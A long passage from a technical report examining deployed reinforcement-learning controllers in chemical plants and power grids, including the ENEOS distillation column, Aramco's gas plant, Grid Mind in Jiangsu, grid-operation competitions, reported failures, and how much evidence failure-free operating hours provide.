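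The team then tested the trained policy against old operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, the team ran the policy on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers retrained it.

For about six months the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This was practical only because they had two numbers to review every 15 minutes, rather than every five seconds.

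Closed-loop control began on 17 January 2022 and lasted 35 days, in which operators would otherwise have made roughly 3,360 rounds of adjustments. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. But one of the plant's staff remembers operators phoning several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The unbroken run therefore also depended on the answers they got.

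The operators had good reasons to feel safe leaving the learned controller on. As Sakura put it, "The AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment worked as before. The team had also planned for the AI system malfunctioning, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

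The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown and ran for the rest of the year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feedstock's composition changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 the column had run this way for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model. That is a long time for this field, though one column provides little evidence about rare failures.

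Yokogawa has given two accounts of what happened after the shutdown. In its announcement of the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) says the same model could remain in use even though the plant had been modified, and presents this as evidence of robustness. In the later customer story, the company says a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after it revised the model using the plant's data. Perhaps the old version would have kept working and the team replaced it anyway. But if the new version was necessary, the episode shows only that engineers can retrain a policy when a plant changes, which is a much weaker claim.

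The policy seems to have been frozen between versions. Yokogawa develops and trains its models away from the control system, and the plant's staff describe building a new model and going back to the current one if it doesn't work. A policy that learned continuously would have no such obvious version to return to. The staff want the new model to keep the liquid level within about 2% of its target, compared with 5% now.

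### Forty percent less steam than what?

The most quoted result from Yokkaichi is a 40% cut in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The figure is therefore not a 40% cut in the plant's total steam use, and it may not be one in the column's heat use either.

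Suppose the column needs 100 units of heat and gets 50 from waste heat and 50 from steam. If the policy raises the waste heat to 70 units, the steam falls to 30, a cut of 40%, while the column still uses 100 units of heat. This is a real saving because the extra waste heat would otherwise have gone unused, but a column with no spare waste heat could not achieve it.

The announcement gives no dates for the manual baseline and no margin of error. Feedstock changed and outdoor temperature varied over a 40°C range, so the result could depend on which months were compared. Noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but there's no reason to treat 40% as precise.

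A comparison with another automatic controller would be more useful. One of the plant's staff says that the AI can operate two valves at once and a human cannot, but that is an advantage of automation in general. Earlier attempts at automation failed, which is some evidence that the problem needed a different method. But the new project also had a dynamic simulator, 18 months of engineering and close attention from the vendor. An MPC controller given the same resources might have saved 10% or 40%, and nobody has reported trying one.

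Outsiders also can't tell how large the sim-to-real gap was, because neither company has published the policy's simulated results next to its real ones. The column had some features that make transfer easier. Its liquid level can be measured, unlike the heat in Darmstadt's tanks, and the controller can correct a mistake at the next adjustment. Engineers also had six months of supervised operation to find and fix errors before the policy had control.

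### A gas plant, and a brewery

Yokogawa (2025) announced a more ambitious installation in October 2025, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas can contain hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out so the plant can reuse it. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes this unit as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive sections of a gas plant.

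Several policies, all trained with FKDPP, now control the unit together. Yokogawa again trained and evaluated them in a simulator before connecting them to the plant's control system and existing safety functions. It introduced them section by section, in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. Introducing them gradually is sensible because each policy changes the conditions the others face. Engineers are more likely to find where a problem started when only one section has changed.

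Initial results show 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. These savings are probably linked, since a plant that circulates less amine has less liquid to heat and pump. Operators still intervene, but much less than before. The companies published these figures while they were still carrying out a detailed evaluation.

Any evaluation should include the purity of the treated gas. Circulating less amine saves steam, but circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the gas. Yokogawa reports better process stability, which is encouraging but isn't a measurement of purity.

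Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese craft brewery, where the software helped manage the temperature of fermenting beer and cut fermentation time by 29%, from 336 hours to 240. He does not report whether this affected the beer's taste.

### From special project to standard function

In February 2023, Yokogawa (2023) began selling FKDPP as a service for its edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment. The service consists of packaged software with optional consulting and training. On 19 November 2026, the company began selling a new version of CENTUM, its main control system for industrial plants. Its Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), says that this version supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard.

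Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news article written by AI agents and published without human review, describes an AI control block that runs inside the field controller, the computer that also runs the ordinary control loops. The block calculates commands from a model trained with FKDPP, and operators monitor it on their usual screens. The article says Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975 and concludes that existing customers can now use the technology without a separate integration project.

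That conclusion is too optimistic, because a standard block makes it easier to connect a policy to the plant, but somebody still has to produce the policy. The same article says that the AI trains on a simulator of the process and that the plant's operator evaluates the model before using it. Those two steps were the slow ones at Yokkaichi. The 30,000 figure is therefore a count of systems that might adopt AI control, and there is no public count of how many use it.

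A simulator is easier to get for some chemical plants than for an office building. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that engineers can adapt a simulator the plant already uses for analysis or staff training, but must commission a new one if the plant has none.

Yokogawa also offers a way to avoid building a simulator by hand. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a process in which software learns a simulator from two years of a plant's records and FKDPP trains a policy in it. The customer then receives the policy with a report on its performance. In the plant described, the policy went into the existing CENTUM system.

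This saves a lot of modelling work, but it brings back the confounding problem that led the hotel team to abandon its learned simulator. Records from operators who adjust valves by hand should vary more than records from fixed rules, which would help, but a simulator can reproduce two years of history very well and still be wrong about what a valve does. A customer could ask Yokogawa to change one setting at a time in the simulator and show that the responses make physical sense, as the Google and Trane engineers did with their models.

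### Plants that keep the decision with people

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses learned models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp but leaves the decisions to operators, as the coal-fired power stations in China did. Evonik described the system, called COMPAS, in its company magazine in November 2026. Engineers built a physical simulation of the process and checked it against operating data. The simulation was too slow for everyday decisions, so they ran more than a million scenarios through it and trained faster models to reproduce the results. COMPAS can now take just seconds to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, while the full calculations took hours.

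COMPAS learns to predict what the plant will do and uses those predictions to look for good operating points. It is not described as RL. Like the Danish heating researchers, Evonik trained on simulated data to cover conditions missing from the plant's records.

One application is the production of 1-butene, which also has to be separated from very similar hydrocarbons. Plants often make the product purer than necessary to be sure of meeting the specification, which uses extra energy. COMPAS helps operators see how far they can reduce that margin. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The team thinks savings of 9–18% are possible in the long term.

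This 6% and the 40% at Yokkaichi are not comparable, so they do not show that closed-loop control is better. Evonik measured steam per unit of product, while ENEOS measured the steam used to hold a liquid level. The two plants also started with different amounts of waste to remove, and both figures come from the companies themselves.

Another way to keep people in charge is to give them a policy they can read. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a method that used batch data to learn a policy in the form of an equation. The researchers then wrote the policy as a block for a conventional industrial control system. It changes only the existing controller's temperature setpoint. In one test, it raised the setpoint to its maximum of 365 K to heat the reactor quickly, then dropped it to the minimum after 100 seconds to avoid overshooting.

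Across four target temperatures, the equation reduced the deviation from the target by between 0.3% and 37.7%. The reactor is a standard benchmark problem, so this is evidence about the method but not about its performance in a production plant. Still, an engineer can inspect an equation before installing it and work out what it will do at the extremes, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi had to learn what their policy would do by watching it.

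| System | What it may change | How it learned | After installation | Who carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS butadiene column | Two valves | Trial and error in a simulator | Apparently frozen, with occasional new versions | The policy, within fixed limits |
| Aramco acid gas removal | Settings across the unit | Trial and error in a simulator | No live learning reported | Several policies, with some operator intervention |
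| Evonik Oxeno's COMPAS | Nothing directly | Over a million simulated scenarios | No live learning reported | The operator |
| Polymerisation benchmark | One temperature setpoint | Recorded batches | Frozen equation | The policy, in a benchmark test |

None of these four systems is known to learn during live operation, unlike the distillation and algae-pond controllers in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*.

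### Why start with work that people did by hand?

Sakura said ENEOS looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions and had a clear objective and useful data, and where better control would noticeably improve stability, quality and energy use. The company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

Such a task is attractive partly because there is more to gain. A well-tuned automatic loop may leave only a few percent to save, and a new controller can easily do worse. An operator who visits two valves every 15 minutes while watching other equipment will leave more room for improvement. Automating the task also saves labour, which matters to an industry that is losing experienced staff. This benefit would remain even if the steam savings were half as large as reported.

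The first trial also had an unusually good fallback, because the people who had always controlled the valves were still on shift and switching off the policy returned the plant to a routine they knew well. That fallback may be weaker after four years, when some operators have rarely had to do the job and newer ones may never have done it. A plant that relies on manual control as its backup has to keep its operators in practice.

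The operators also wanted the help. They had complained of a heavy workload and had already tried to automate the valves. When one of them later asked younger colleagues at a workshop where else they would like to use FKDPP, they made more suggestions than he expected. Engineers would probably have been less welcoming if the project had begun by replacing a controller they were proud of.

But this way of choosing tasks limits what the successes can prove. Engineers looked for a slow process with good measurements, a clear goal and a weak baseline, conditions in which a policy from an imperfect simulator should do well. Vendors then chose which projects to publicise. The record from Yokkaichi is good evidence that a learned policy can do a job like this for years, but much weaker evidence that one could replace a well-tuned MPC controller or run a whole plant.

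ENEOS would like to try learned control on the downstream polymerisation plant next, and its staff expect it to be difficult. Polymerisation often releases heat, and a hotter reaction runs faster and releases still more, so a mistake can grow while the controller waits for its next reading. The plant would therefore be a more informative test than a second distillation column.

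## What has been tried on electricity grids, and who keeps control?

A polymerisation reactor can go out of control between two readings of its controller, but an electricity grid can fail much faster, and a mistake can black out a city. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines almost at once, and the relays that disconnect faulty equipment have to act within milliseconds. Some emergency controls must respond within 100–300 milliseconds, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024).

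The best-known learning controllers for grids act every five minutes, like the ones in buildings. That is too slow to save a grid that is already failing, so they have to leave the grid in a state that can survive the next failure without further control actions.

### The N-1 rule

Under what grid operators call the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Suppose two identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. Together they could deliver 200, but if one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the rule limits the total to 100. With three such lines, the limit is 200 megawatts.

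Trial and error on the live grid would teach a controller to break this rule. Suppose the controller imports 120 megawatts over the two lines because that is cheaper than running a local power station, and one of the lines fails about once in ten years. Ten years contain about 1.05 million five-minute steps, so the controller would be rewarded about a million times for each overload. Its experience would not show that the setting was dangerous until a line failed. To learn the rule, it needs a simulator in which lines fail often, or a separate calculation of what each failure would do.

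A grid can lose its N-1 security, the ability to keep operating within limits after any single component fails, while all its readings remain normal. A hot-water tank, by contrast, gets colder as it approaches its limit.

### What a good grid model leaves out

Transmission grids, which carry power over long distances at high voltage, have much better models than buildings do. The control room's energy management system estimates the state of the grid every few minutes, and a power-flow program calculates what a change would do. At every node, or "bus", the calculation has to satisfy

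power generated − power used = power flowing out along the lines

The flow along each line depends on the voltages at its two ends and on the line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. Control rooms already rely on software that calculates these flows, so a policy can train on the same software.

However, an ordinary power-flow calculation describes the grid after it has settled and leaves out much of what happens before then. Suppose one line fails and the load on a neighbouring line rises to 140% of its rating. The calculation shows an overload, but on the real grid a relay may disconnect the second line too, shifting its load to a third. A simulator reproduces this sequence only if somebody has entered the relay settings and modelled the relays' timing.

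Customers' equipment causes similar surprises. The inverters that connect rooftop solar panels to the grid shut down if the voltage goes outside a set range. If a thousand 5-kilowatt systems do this together, the grid loses 5 megawatts, and the grid company may not know the settings or how many panels were running. Batteries also cause errors. Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025), in *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, warn that policies trained in ideal simulators fail on real networks, because the simulators often neglect battery losses and the sensors that measure charge can be noisy or biased.

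Models are weakest in distribution networks, the local lines that bring power to homes, because these have few sensors and poorly known line data. For a street that exports solar power, a rough formula is

voltage rise, as a share of normal ≈ line resistance × exported power ÷ voltage²

If 50 kilowatts flows out of a street on a 400-volt line with a resistance of 0.2 ohms, the voltage at the far end rises by 6.3%, which exceeds a typical 5% limit. If the resistance is really 0.15 ohms, the rise is 4.7%, within the limit. A sensor at the substation could measure a normal voltage in both cases.

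Simulators also leave out people. Staff at power stations and neighbouring grids respond to problems, sometimes after a phone call, and control room operators may change a setting just before the policy does. A policy trained in such a simulator could learn to correct a problem that someone else is already correcting.

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler kind of model error, wrong line data. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with ISO New England, a US grid operator. They trained policies on models of small test grids in which every line's impedance could be wrong by up to 20%, then tested the policies on the correct models. The policies still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, though they were less effective at reducing power losses. This is encouraging, but the faulty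 models still contained every component, and a policy may tolerate wrong impedances much better than a missing relay.

The team also used ISO New England's own grid model, which has about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches after simplification. A policy trained on 20 selected outages, some involving two components, corrected the voltages in one step in 5,000 test cases built from ten new outages. This is good evidence that the policy had not just memorised its training cases. But 3,400 branches can fail in about 5.8 million pairs, so ten outages are a very small sample, and the dangerous pairs may be rare. Despite the paper's title, all of these tests were simulated.

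### Grid Mind: from fourteen nodes to a control centre

The most prominent attempt to bring RL into a grid control room is Grid Mind, a voltage-control system from GEIRI North America, a research institute in California. State Grid's power company in the Chinese province of Jiangsu sponsored it. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system on a standard simulated grid with 14 buses. The policy chose voltage setpoints for five generators to keep every bus between 95% and 105% of its normal voltage while demand varied at random. After 10,000 training cases, it usually succeeded in one step.

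That test was much easier than it looked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined it and found that voltages on this grid never fell too low, even at the highest demand. The only problem was high voltage, and three generators start above the upper limit in the standard version of the grid. The policy had learned two fixed sets of setpoints that worked in every scenario, and an engineer could have written either set by hand.

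In their presentation *Grid Mind* (2019), Shi and Wang show a supervisor verifying each action their system suggests before it is implemented, but they do not specify whether the supervisor is a person or a program. They expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an automatic grid operator in the long term.

The system moved into the Jiangsu control centre in November 2019. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, describe how it worked on the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, five power plants and around 100 lines:

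1. Every five minutes, the energy management system supplied a snapshot of the grid.
2. The policy read the voltages and line flows and chose a voltage setpoint for each power plant, which applied to all of the plant's generators.
3. A power-flow program calculated the effect.
4. If any voltage or line flow was outside its limits, the reward was normally negative. Otherwise, a cut in transmission losses earned 50 points plus 10 for each percentage point saved, and a rise of 2% or more cost 100 points.
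5. Several copies of the policy trained in parallel, and the team updated them twice a week.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The policy found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced transmission losses by an average of 3.64%. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 snapshots. The policy corrected 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five.

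### Did it control the grid?

These results probably came from calculations, while the power plants kept following their existing setpoints. Diao and colleagues describe the results as numerical simulations in a real-time operating environment and do not report sending the calculated setpoints to the plants. They also mention a separate pilot, still under way, to apply a policy's commands in closed loop, switching capacitors and reactors (devices that raise or lower voltage) in one small zone. That pilot would have been a strange next step if the main system already controlled the plants directly.

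The main system therefore ran in shadow mode, or at most in advisory mode. Its "online training" used live snapshots, but the power-flow program calculated the effects of each action. The policy performed badly on the first 150 snapshots, which would have been alarming on a real grid but did no harm in simulation.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the figures. First, six weeks of snapshots at five-minute intervals should total about 12,100, but some 40% are missing. The team used only snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution, which may explain part of the gap. If it explains much of the gap, the missing snapshots could include some of the hardest cases. Second, in the offline test, the team copied the snapshots before shuffling them and setting aside 20% for testing, so at least four in five test snapshots probably had an identical copy in the training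 data.

The reduction in losses may not require much learning either. For a line that delivers a given amount of power,

loss ≈ resistance × (power ÷ voltage)²

so raising the voltage by 1.9% cuts the loss by about 3.6%. The permitted range in Jiangsu was 97–107% of normal, which leaves room for a rule that simply keeps voltages fairly high. The real calculation is harder, because power also flows between plants to support the voltage, but such a rule would have made a useful baseline.

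*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes tests of a later system in a provincial control centre in East China where conventional automatic voltage control already ran around the clock. The policy's changes, added to those of the existing system, reduced losses by about 1%. The two grids are different, so the drop from the earlier 3.6% to 1% doesn't measure the value of conventional control, but a smaller gain would be expected where that control had already made some of the easy savings. The study again used power-flow software to calculate the effects.

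It also tested a policy that adjusted the output of 150 generators to keep five busy transmission routes below 90% of their limits. With 51,891 snapshots available for training and testing, the policy managed this in at most three rounds of changes. Changing generators' output is a more serious intervention than adjusting their voltage, because somebody has to pay for the fuel and the lost sales, so success in the simulator is a weaker reason to let the policy act on a real grid.

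### A dozen guesses

Some of the Grid Mind researchers then tested whether this kind of voltage control needed reinforcement learning (RL). In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) took 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from early 2020, each with a voltage or line flow outside its limits, and kept 1,000 for testing. They compared RL with random setpoints and with a neural network trained to imitate random setpoints that had worked.

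| Method | Unsolved test cases, out of 1,000 | Average steps per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random setpoints, up to 1,000 attempts | 13 | 12.0 |
| RL with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| RL, always the preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random attempts | 21 | 1 |

Imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning and took less time to train. Random guessing left the fewest cases unsolved and needed only about twelve attempts on average. Random setpoints should not go straight to a power plant, but a control room with a fast power-flow program could try a dozen in software and send only one that works.

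RL had little to contribute in the Jiangsu work because each snapshot was a separate problem that ended once the voltages were back within limits, so there was nothing to plan. RL would be more useful for a battery that has to save energy for the evening or a device that can switch only a few times a day. The Jiangsu results are therefore weak evidence about learned planning on grids, even if every setpoint would have worked as calculated.

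### A competition to run a simulated grid

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions set a harder problem. RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, started them to attract machine-learning researchers. The competitions used an open-source simulator called Grid2Op because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, researchers could not train on the physical network.

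The main task is to keep power lines from overloading by changing how they connect. Many substations have two busbars, the metal bars where lines meet, and an operator can choose which lines connect to which bar. Splitting the lines between the bars sends power along different paths without burning extra fuel. The number of possible arrangements makes the task difficult. A substation with six connections has 32, and ten such substations together have about a million billion.

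The first competition, in 2019, used a 14-bus grid and scenarios that lasted one to three days, or 288 to 864 steps. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes scenarios with no overload, which exposed controllers that acted unnecessarily, and others where the overload went away by itself. The winning method was a form of Q-learning with a neural network. All participants first reduced the number of actions their controllers could consider. One of the best controllers chose from a set of actions that its developers had selected through extensive analysis, and began its training by imitating good decisions.

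Four of the top five teams on each of the 2020 competition's two tracks used RL. But *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) found that all of these RL controllers also simulated candidate actions before choosing one. The learned policy narrowed the search, and a conventional calculation determined the final choice. The remaining team on each track reached the top five without RL, which limits how much of the performance can be due to learning.

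The 2022 competition made the task harder by adding several batteries and much more renewable energy. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports promising results from combining several trained policies at random. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts ideas from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark made with transmission operators, divides control among several policies that each see only part of the grid, and current methods struggle with it.

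The competitions are good evidence that a policy can find useful switching actions in an enormous set. They are much weaker evidence that the final check, which all the RL controllers in the 2020 top five relied on, would work on a real grid. In a competition, the model that checks an action can contain the same lines and switches as the grid that carries it out. In a control room, the check is limited by the quality of the latest measurements and the relay model. A real switch can also stick, and a command can arrive late or not at all.

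Some researchers are now trying to close these gaps. *RL2Grid* (2025), another benchmark, argues that more realistic grid simulators are needed before deployment. In a talk at an energy software conference, Jendrian (2026) describes training a policy with the N-1 calculation built in, so that it learns from the effects of hypothetical failures. The demonstration includes a map of line loadings and a panel for running the security analysis, which suits a tool for operators better than a controller that replaces them.

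### How much experimenting has a grid allowed?

None of these network projects is reported to have explored on a live grid. Grid Mind trained on live data, but the effects of its actions were simulated, and the competitions ran entirely in software. The small voltage zone in Jiangsu came closest to closed-loop control of a network, but the pilot was still under way in December 2020 and that account gives no results. Even closed-loop control would not involve exploration if the policy was frozen.

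*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists public examples of RL in real energy systems, and none controls a grid. They include building cooling, Chinese coal-fired power stations that followed DeepThermal's recommendations, and a system from Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA that tunes four gas turbines. The turbine system learns with a digital model of the machines. It adjusts how they burn fuel, so a mistake would affect a power station before the grid.

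The list contains no wind farm, network of household batteries or demand-response programme (which pays customers to shift their electricity use). It also leaves out the Jiangsu system, so it is incomplete and can't show that nobody has tried learning-based control in these settings. The review recommends starting with microgrids, buildings and demand response, where a failure would affect fewer people, then moving to regional grids.

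The clearest case of live exploration with grid-connected equipment is on the customer's side of the meter. In the Belgian test by Ruddick and colleagues, an RL policy kept learning while it controlled real household batteries in closed loop, and an error in its safety filter tripped one breaker.

A single house is a sensible place to experiment because it barely affects the surrounding grid. But a company that installs the same policy in 100,000 homes could cause a problem that testing one house at a time would never reveal. If each battery changes its output by 5 kilowatts in response to the same price at the same moment, demand changes by 500 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces.

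Learned policies can compute actions fast enough to control a transmission grid, but those actions can leave lines overloaded. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies were tested on operating data from the East China Grid. They had to restore the grid's frequency, which drifts when supply and demand do not match, and they chose an action in less than 20 milliseconds. Three of them corrected the frequency in every test case but left overloaded lines in 16, 68 and 86 cases, which an operator watching only the frequency would have missed.

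For now, operators and conventional automation remain in charge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) still describes real-world deployment as limited, partly because standard RL gives no firm guarantee against a rare catastrophic action. It proposes a policy that makes the strategic choices and passes its actions through a safety filter. The 2024 review considers RL unsuitable for the most critical jobs, such as protective relays and the central decisions about which power stations run, because conventional optimisation and MPC offer firmer assurance that the grid will stay within its limits.

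Adjusting voltage setpoints would be a better first experiment than switching lines. Operators already change setpoints throughout the day, and small changes within the permitted range are easy to reverse. A power-flow program could first check each change against the N-1 rule, and the existing voltage control could stay on as the fallback. Such a trial would at least show whether the calculated savings appear in meter readings, which cannot be determined from the Jiangsu figures.

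## What has gone wrong, and how much of it would be reported?

The clearest accident in these trials is the tripped circuit breaker in one of the Belgian test houses. The trial teams reported cold rooms, wasted electricity, safety routines that had to intervene, and a great deal of debugging, but no injuries or lasting damage to equipment.

These cases come from trial papers, company announcements and talks, mostly by people who built or bought the controllers. None are from incident databases, regulators' files or maintenance logs, so we can't tell from them how often learning controllers fail.

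Failures of conventional automation belong on a separate list. A stuck valve, a broken meter or a break-in to the building management system causes trouble under hand-written rules too. An ordinary fault counts as a failure of the learning controller only if the controller responds badly to it or learns the wrong thing from it.

### What failed, and what caught it

| Cause | What happened | What caught it | Known cost |
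|---|---|---|---|
| Missing limit | A safety filter in Belgium ignored reactive power | The main circuit breaker | One test house lost power |
| Conflicting limits | The Google and Trane controller had no permitted action | Automatic return to the old rules | Debugging and lost time in control |
| Reward undervalued comfort | The Indiana house got cold on the second day | The occupants, and the controller's own updates | Discomfort |
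| Equipment missing from the simulator | A Berkeley test cell ran its heating in August at the peak price | Researchers checking the results | Wasted electricity |
| Probably too few hot days in training | A later Berkeley policy kept the cooling water too warm | A separate safety routine, an hour later | A warm room |
| Not fully explained | Darmstadt's supply temperature missed its target by 3.5 K on average | Measurements; the fallback range was too wide | Poorer heat supply |
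| Lost communication | The Indiana trial stopped five times | The research team | About a week of data |
| Handover to people | ENEOS operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI | Engineers who answered the phone | None reported |

Fixed devices, old rules and people caught most of these problems. Only in Indiana did the learning itself help to correct one.

The published accounts also leave gaps. Luo and colleagues' graph of savings is flat for part of August, when the experiment paused, but they do not explain why. The reason could have been a holiday, a repair or a serious problem. Both the software team and Trane could switch the controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but the paper does not report how often either did.

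### The causes, one at a time

Bad sensor data does more harm to a controller that keeps learning than to a fixed one, because the controller also trains on each false reading. Ali and colleagues built five checks into their hotel system's temperature forecaster, which updates itself every five minutes. The checks include limiting readings to a plausible range, filling gaps from the same unit's usual pattern at that time of day, and capping how far one update can move the model. When the team replayed old hotel records, three false jumps of 3.3 to 5.1°C disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles, or 45 minutes.

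That cap protects against a single bad reading, but not against a thermometer that drifts by one degree. The drifted readings stay within the plausible range, so the model learns from the same error 288 times a day.

The Google and Trane software filled short gaps with earlier readings from the same sensor. This is reasonable for the temperature of a large body of water, which changes slowly, but riskier for a pump, which may have stopped since the last reading.

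Engineers' accounts are likely to overrepresent conflicting limits relative to missing limits. When limits conflict, the controller has no permitted action, so the plant returns to its old rules and somebody investigates. A missing limit doesn't stop the controller, which carries on until a breaker trips or a room gets cold.

The hotel project is the best example of a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. Its comfort penalty grows as a room moves away from its target temperature but reaches its maximum at 2°C. A room six degrees too warm gets the same penalty as one two degrees too warm, and cooling it by three degrees doesn't in itself reduce the penalty. In one simulated training run, 11–51% of steps were more than 2°C off target, where the reward gave no signal for small improvements. The team caught this in simulation, along with the energy bonus that would have rewarded a closed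 valve. Such a mistake is harder to notice on a live site, because the controller's score can look good while the room is very uncomfortable.

Equipment changes have produced more warnings than accidents. The Google and Trane controller learned to work around thermometer errors, so correcting those errors could make it perform worse. Technicians are right to recalibrate the thermometers, but they have no obvious reason to warn the software team.

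Communication can also fail while every screen looks normal. In tests of the hotel software, 78 of 104 units showed the learning controller as active when it was issuing no commands. On a live site, operators would have mistaken the old controller for the new one, and the new one would have been credited with any savings. Ali and colleagues designed their software not to start if a saved model does not fit the program, because a learner that silently starts from scratch "serves noise while appearing healthy".

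The same system has two rules for handing over control, and the first is much better than the second. The first limits each valve movement to ten points from the last command carried out, whichever controller issued it, so the valve cannot jump at a handover. The second returns a unit to the old controller only when the unit's measured violation rate reaches 60%. If a violation means a room outside its comfort limits, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the policy could break those limits more than half the time and keep control. Neither rule has been tested in a live handover, because the controller has run only in shadow mode.

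Returning to the learned policy automatically after a fallback, as in Darmstadt, takes less work than Trane's manual switch, but it means a recurring fault can turn the controller off and on for weeks without anyone investigating the cause.

### What 35 days without a failure prove

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without failing is

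probability of no failures = e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours with no failures, therefore,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The first closed-loop run at ENEOS lasted 35 days, or 840 hours, which gives an upper bound of 0.0036 failures an hour, or about one every twelve days on average. A policy that failed that often would still have a one in twenty chance of completing such a run without a failure. The run was therefore too short to rule out that failure rate, though it doesn't show that the ENEOS policy fails that often.

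IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a control function may fail when safety depends on it. For functions that work continuously, the lowest of its four safety integrity levels requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or fewer than one in about eleven years.

| Record with no failures | Hours | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year | Multiple of the lowest level's ceiling |
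|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ENEOS run | 840 | 0.0036 | 31 | About 360 |
| Chinese data centre, air temperature only | 2,000 | 0.0015 | 13 | 150 |
| Four years at ENEOS, if every hour counts | 35,000 | 0.000086 | 0.75 | About 9 |
| Needed for the lowest level | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.09 | 1 |

One controller would need 34 years to collect 300,000 hours. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 470,000 hours, because the upper bound after one failure is roughly 4.7 ÷ n.

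Running many controllers at once adds operating hours quickly, but not necessarily much evidence. If the hotel's 104 units ran under the learned policy for 120 days, they would collect about 300,000 unit-hours. But they would share the same policy, small computer and summer weather. A heatwave that made the policy fail in one room would probably make it fail in many others, so the evidence could be worth little more than the 2,880 hours from a single unit.

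The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same. A policy that changes every night has a record of at most 24 hours, which gives an upper bound of 0.125 failures an hour. Yesterday's record is relevant only if something limits how much the policy can change overnight. The case for the policy's safety must therefore rest largely on the fixed limits around it.

The record also has to cover similar operating conditions, since a summer without failures provides little evidence about whether pipes will freeze in winter. A failure appears in the record only if somebody notices it, and people may well miss slow wear or discomfort in a room whose occupants have stopped complaining.

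### Why an interlock changes what must be shown

The ENEOS policy does not have to meet that ceiling on its own, because the plant has separate alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment. For a hazard that an interlock covers,

accidents per year = times per year the interlock has to act × chance that it fails when needed

IEC 61508 has a second scale for protection that has to act no more than once a year. On this scale, an interlock at the lowest level may fail at most one time in ten, and one at the next level at most one time in a hundred.

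Suppose a controller pushes the plant to its interlock 0.75 times a year, the upper bound from four years with none, and the interlock fails one time in a hundred. That gives 0.0075 accidents a year, or about one every 130 years. At 31 demands a year, the upper bound from the first ENEOS run, the scale for occasional use no longer applies, and the interlock has to meet a limit on failures per hour.

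The owner therefore needs evidence that the controller will trigger the interlock at most once a year. That takes 3 × 8,760 hours, or three clean years instead of 34. Those years are clean only if the interlock never has to stop the controller from causing an accident, which is a stricter requirement than having no accidents.

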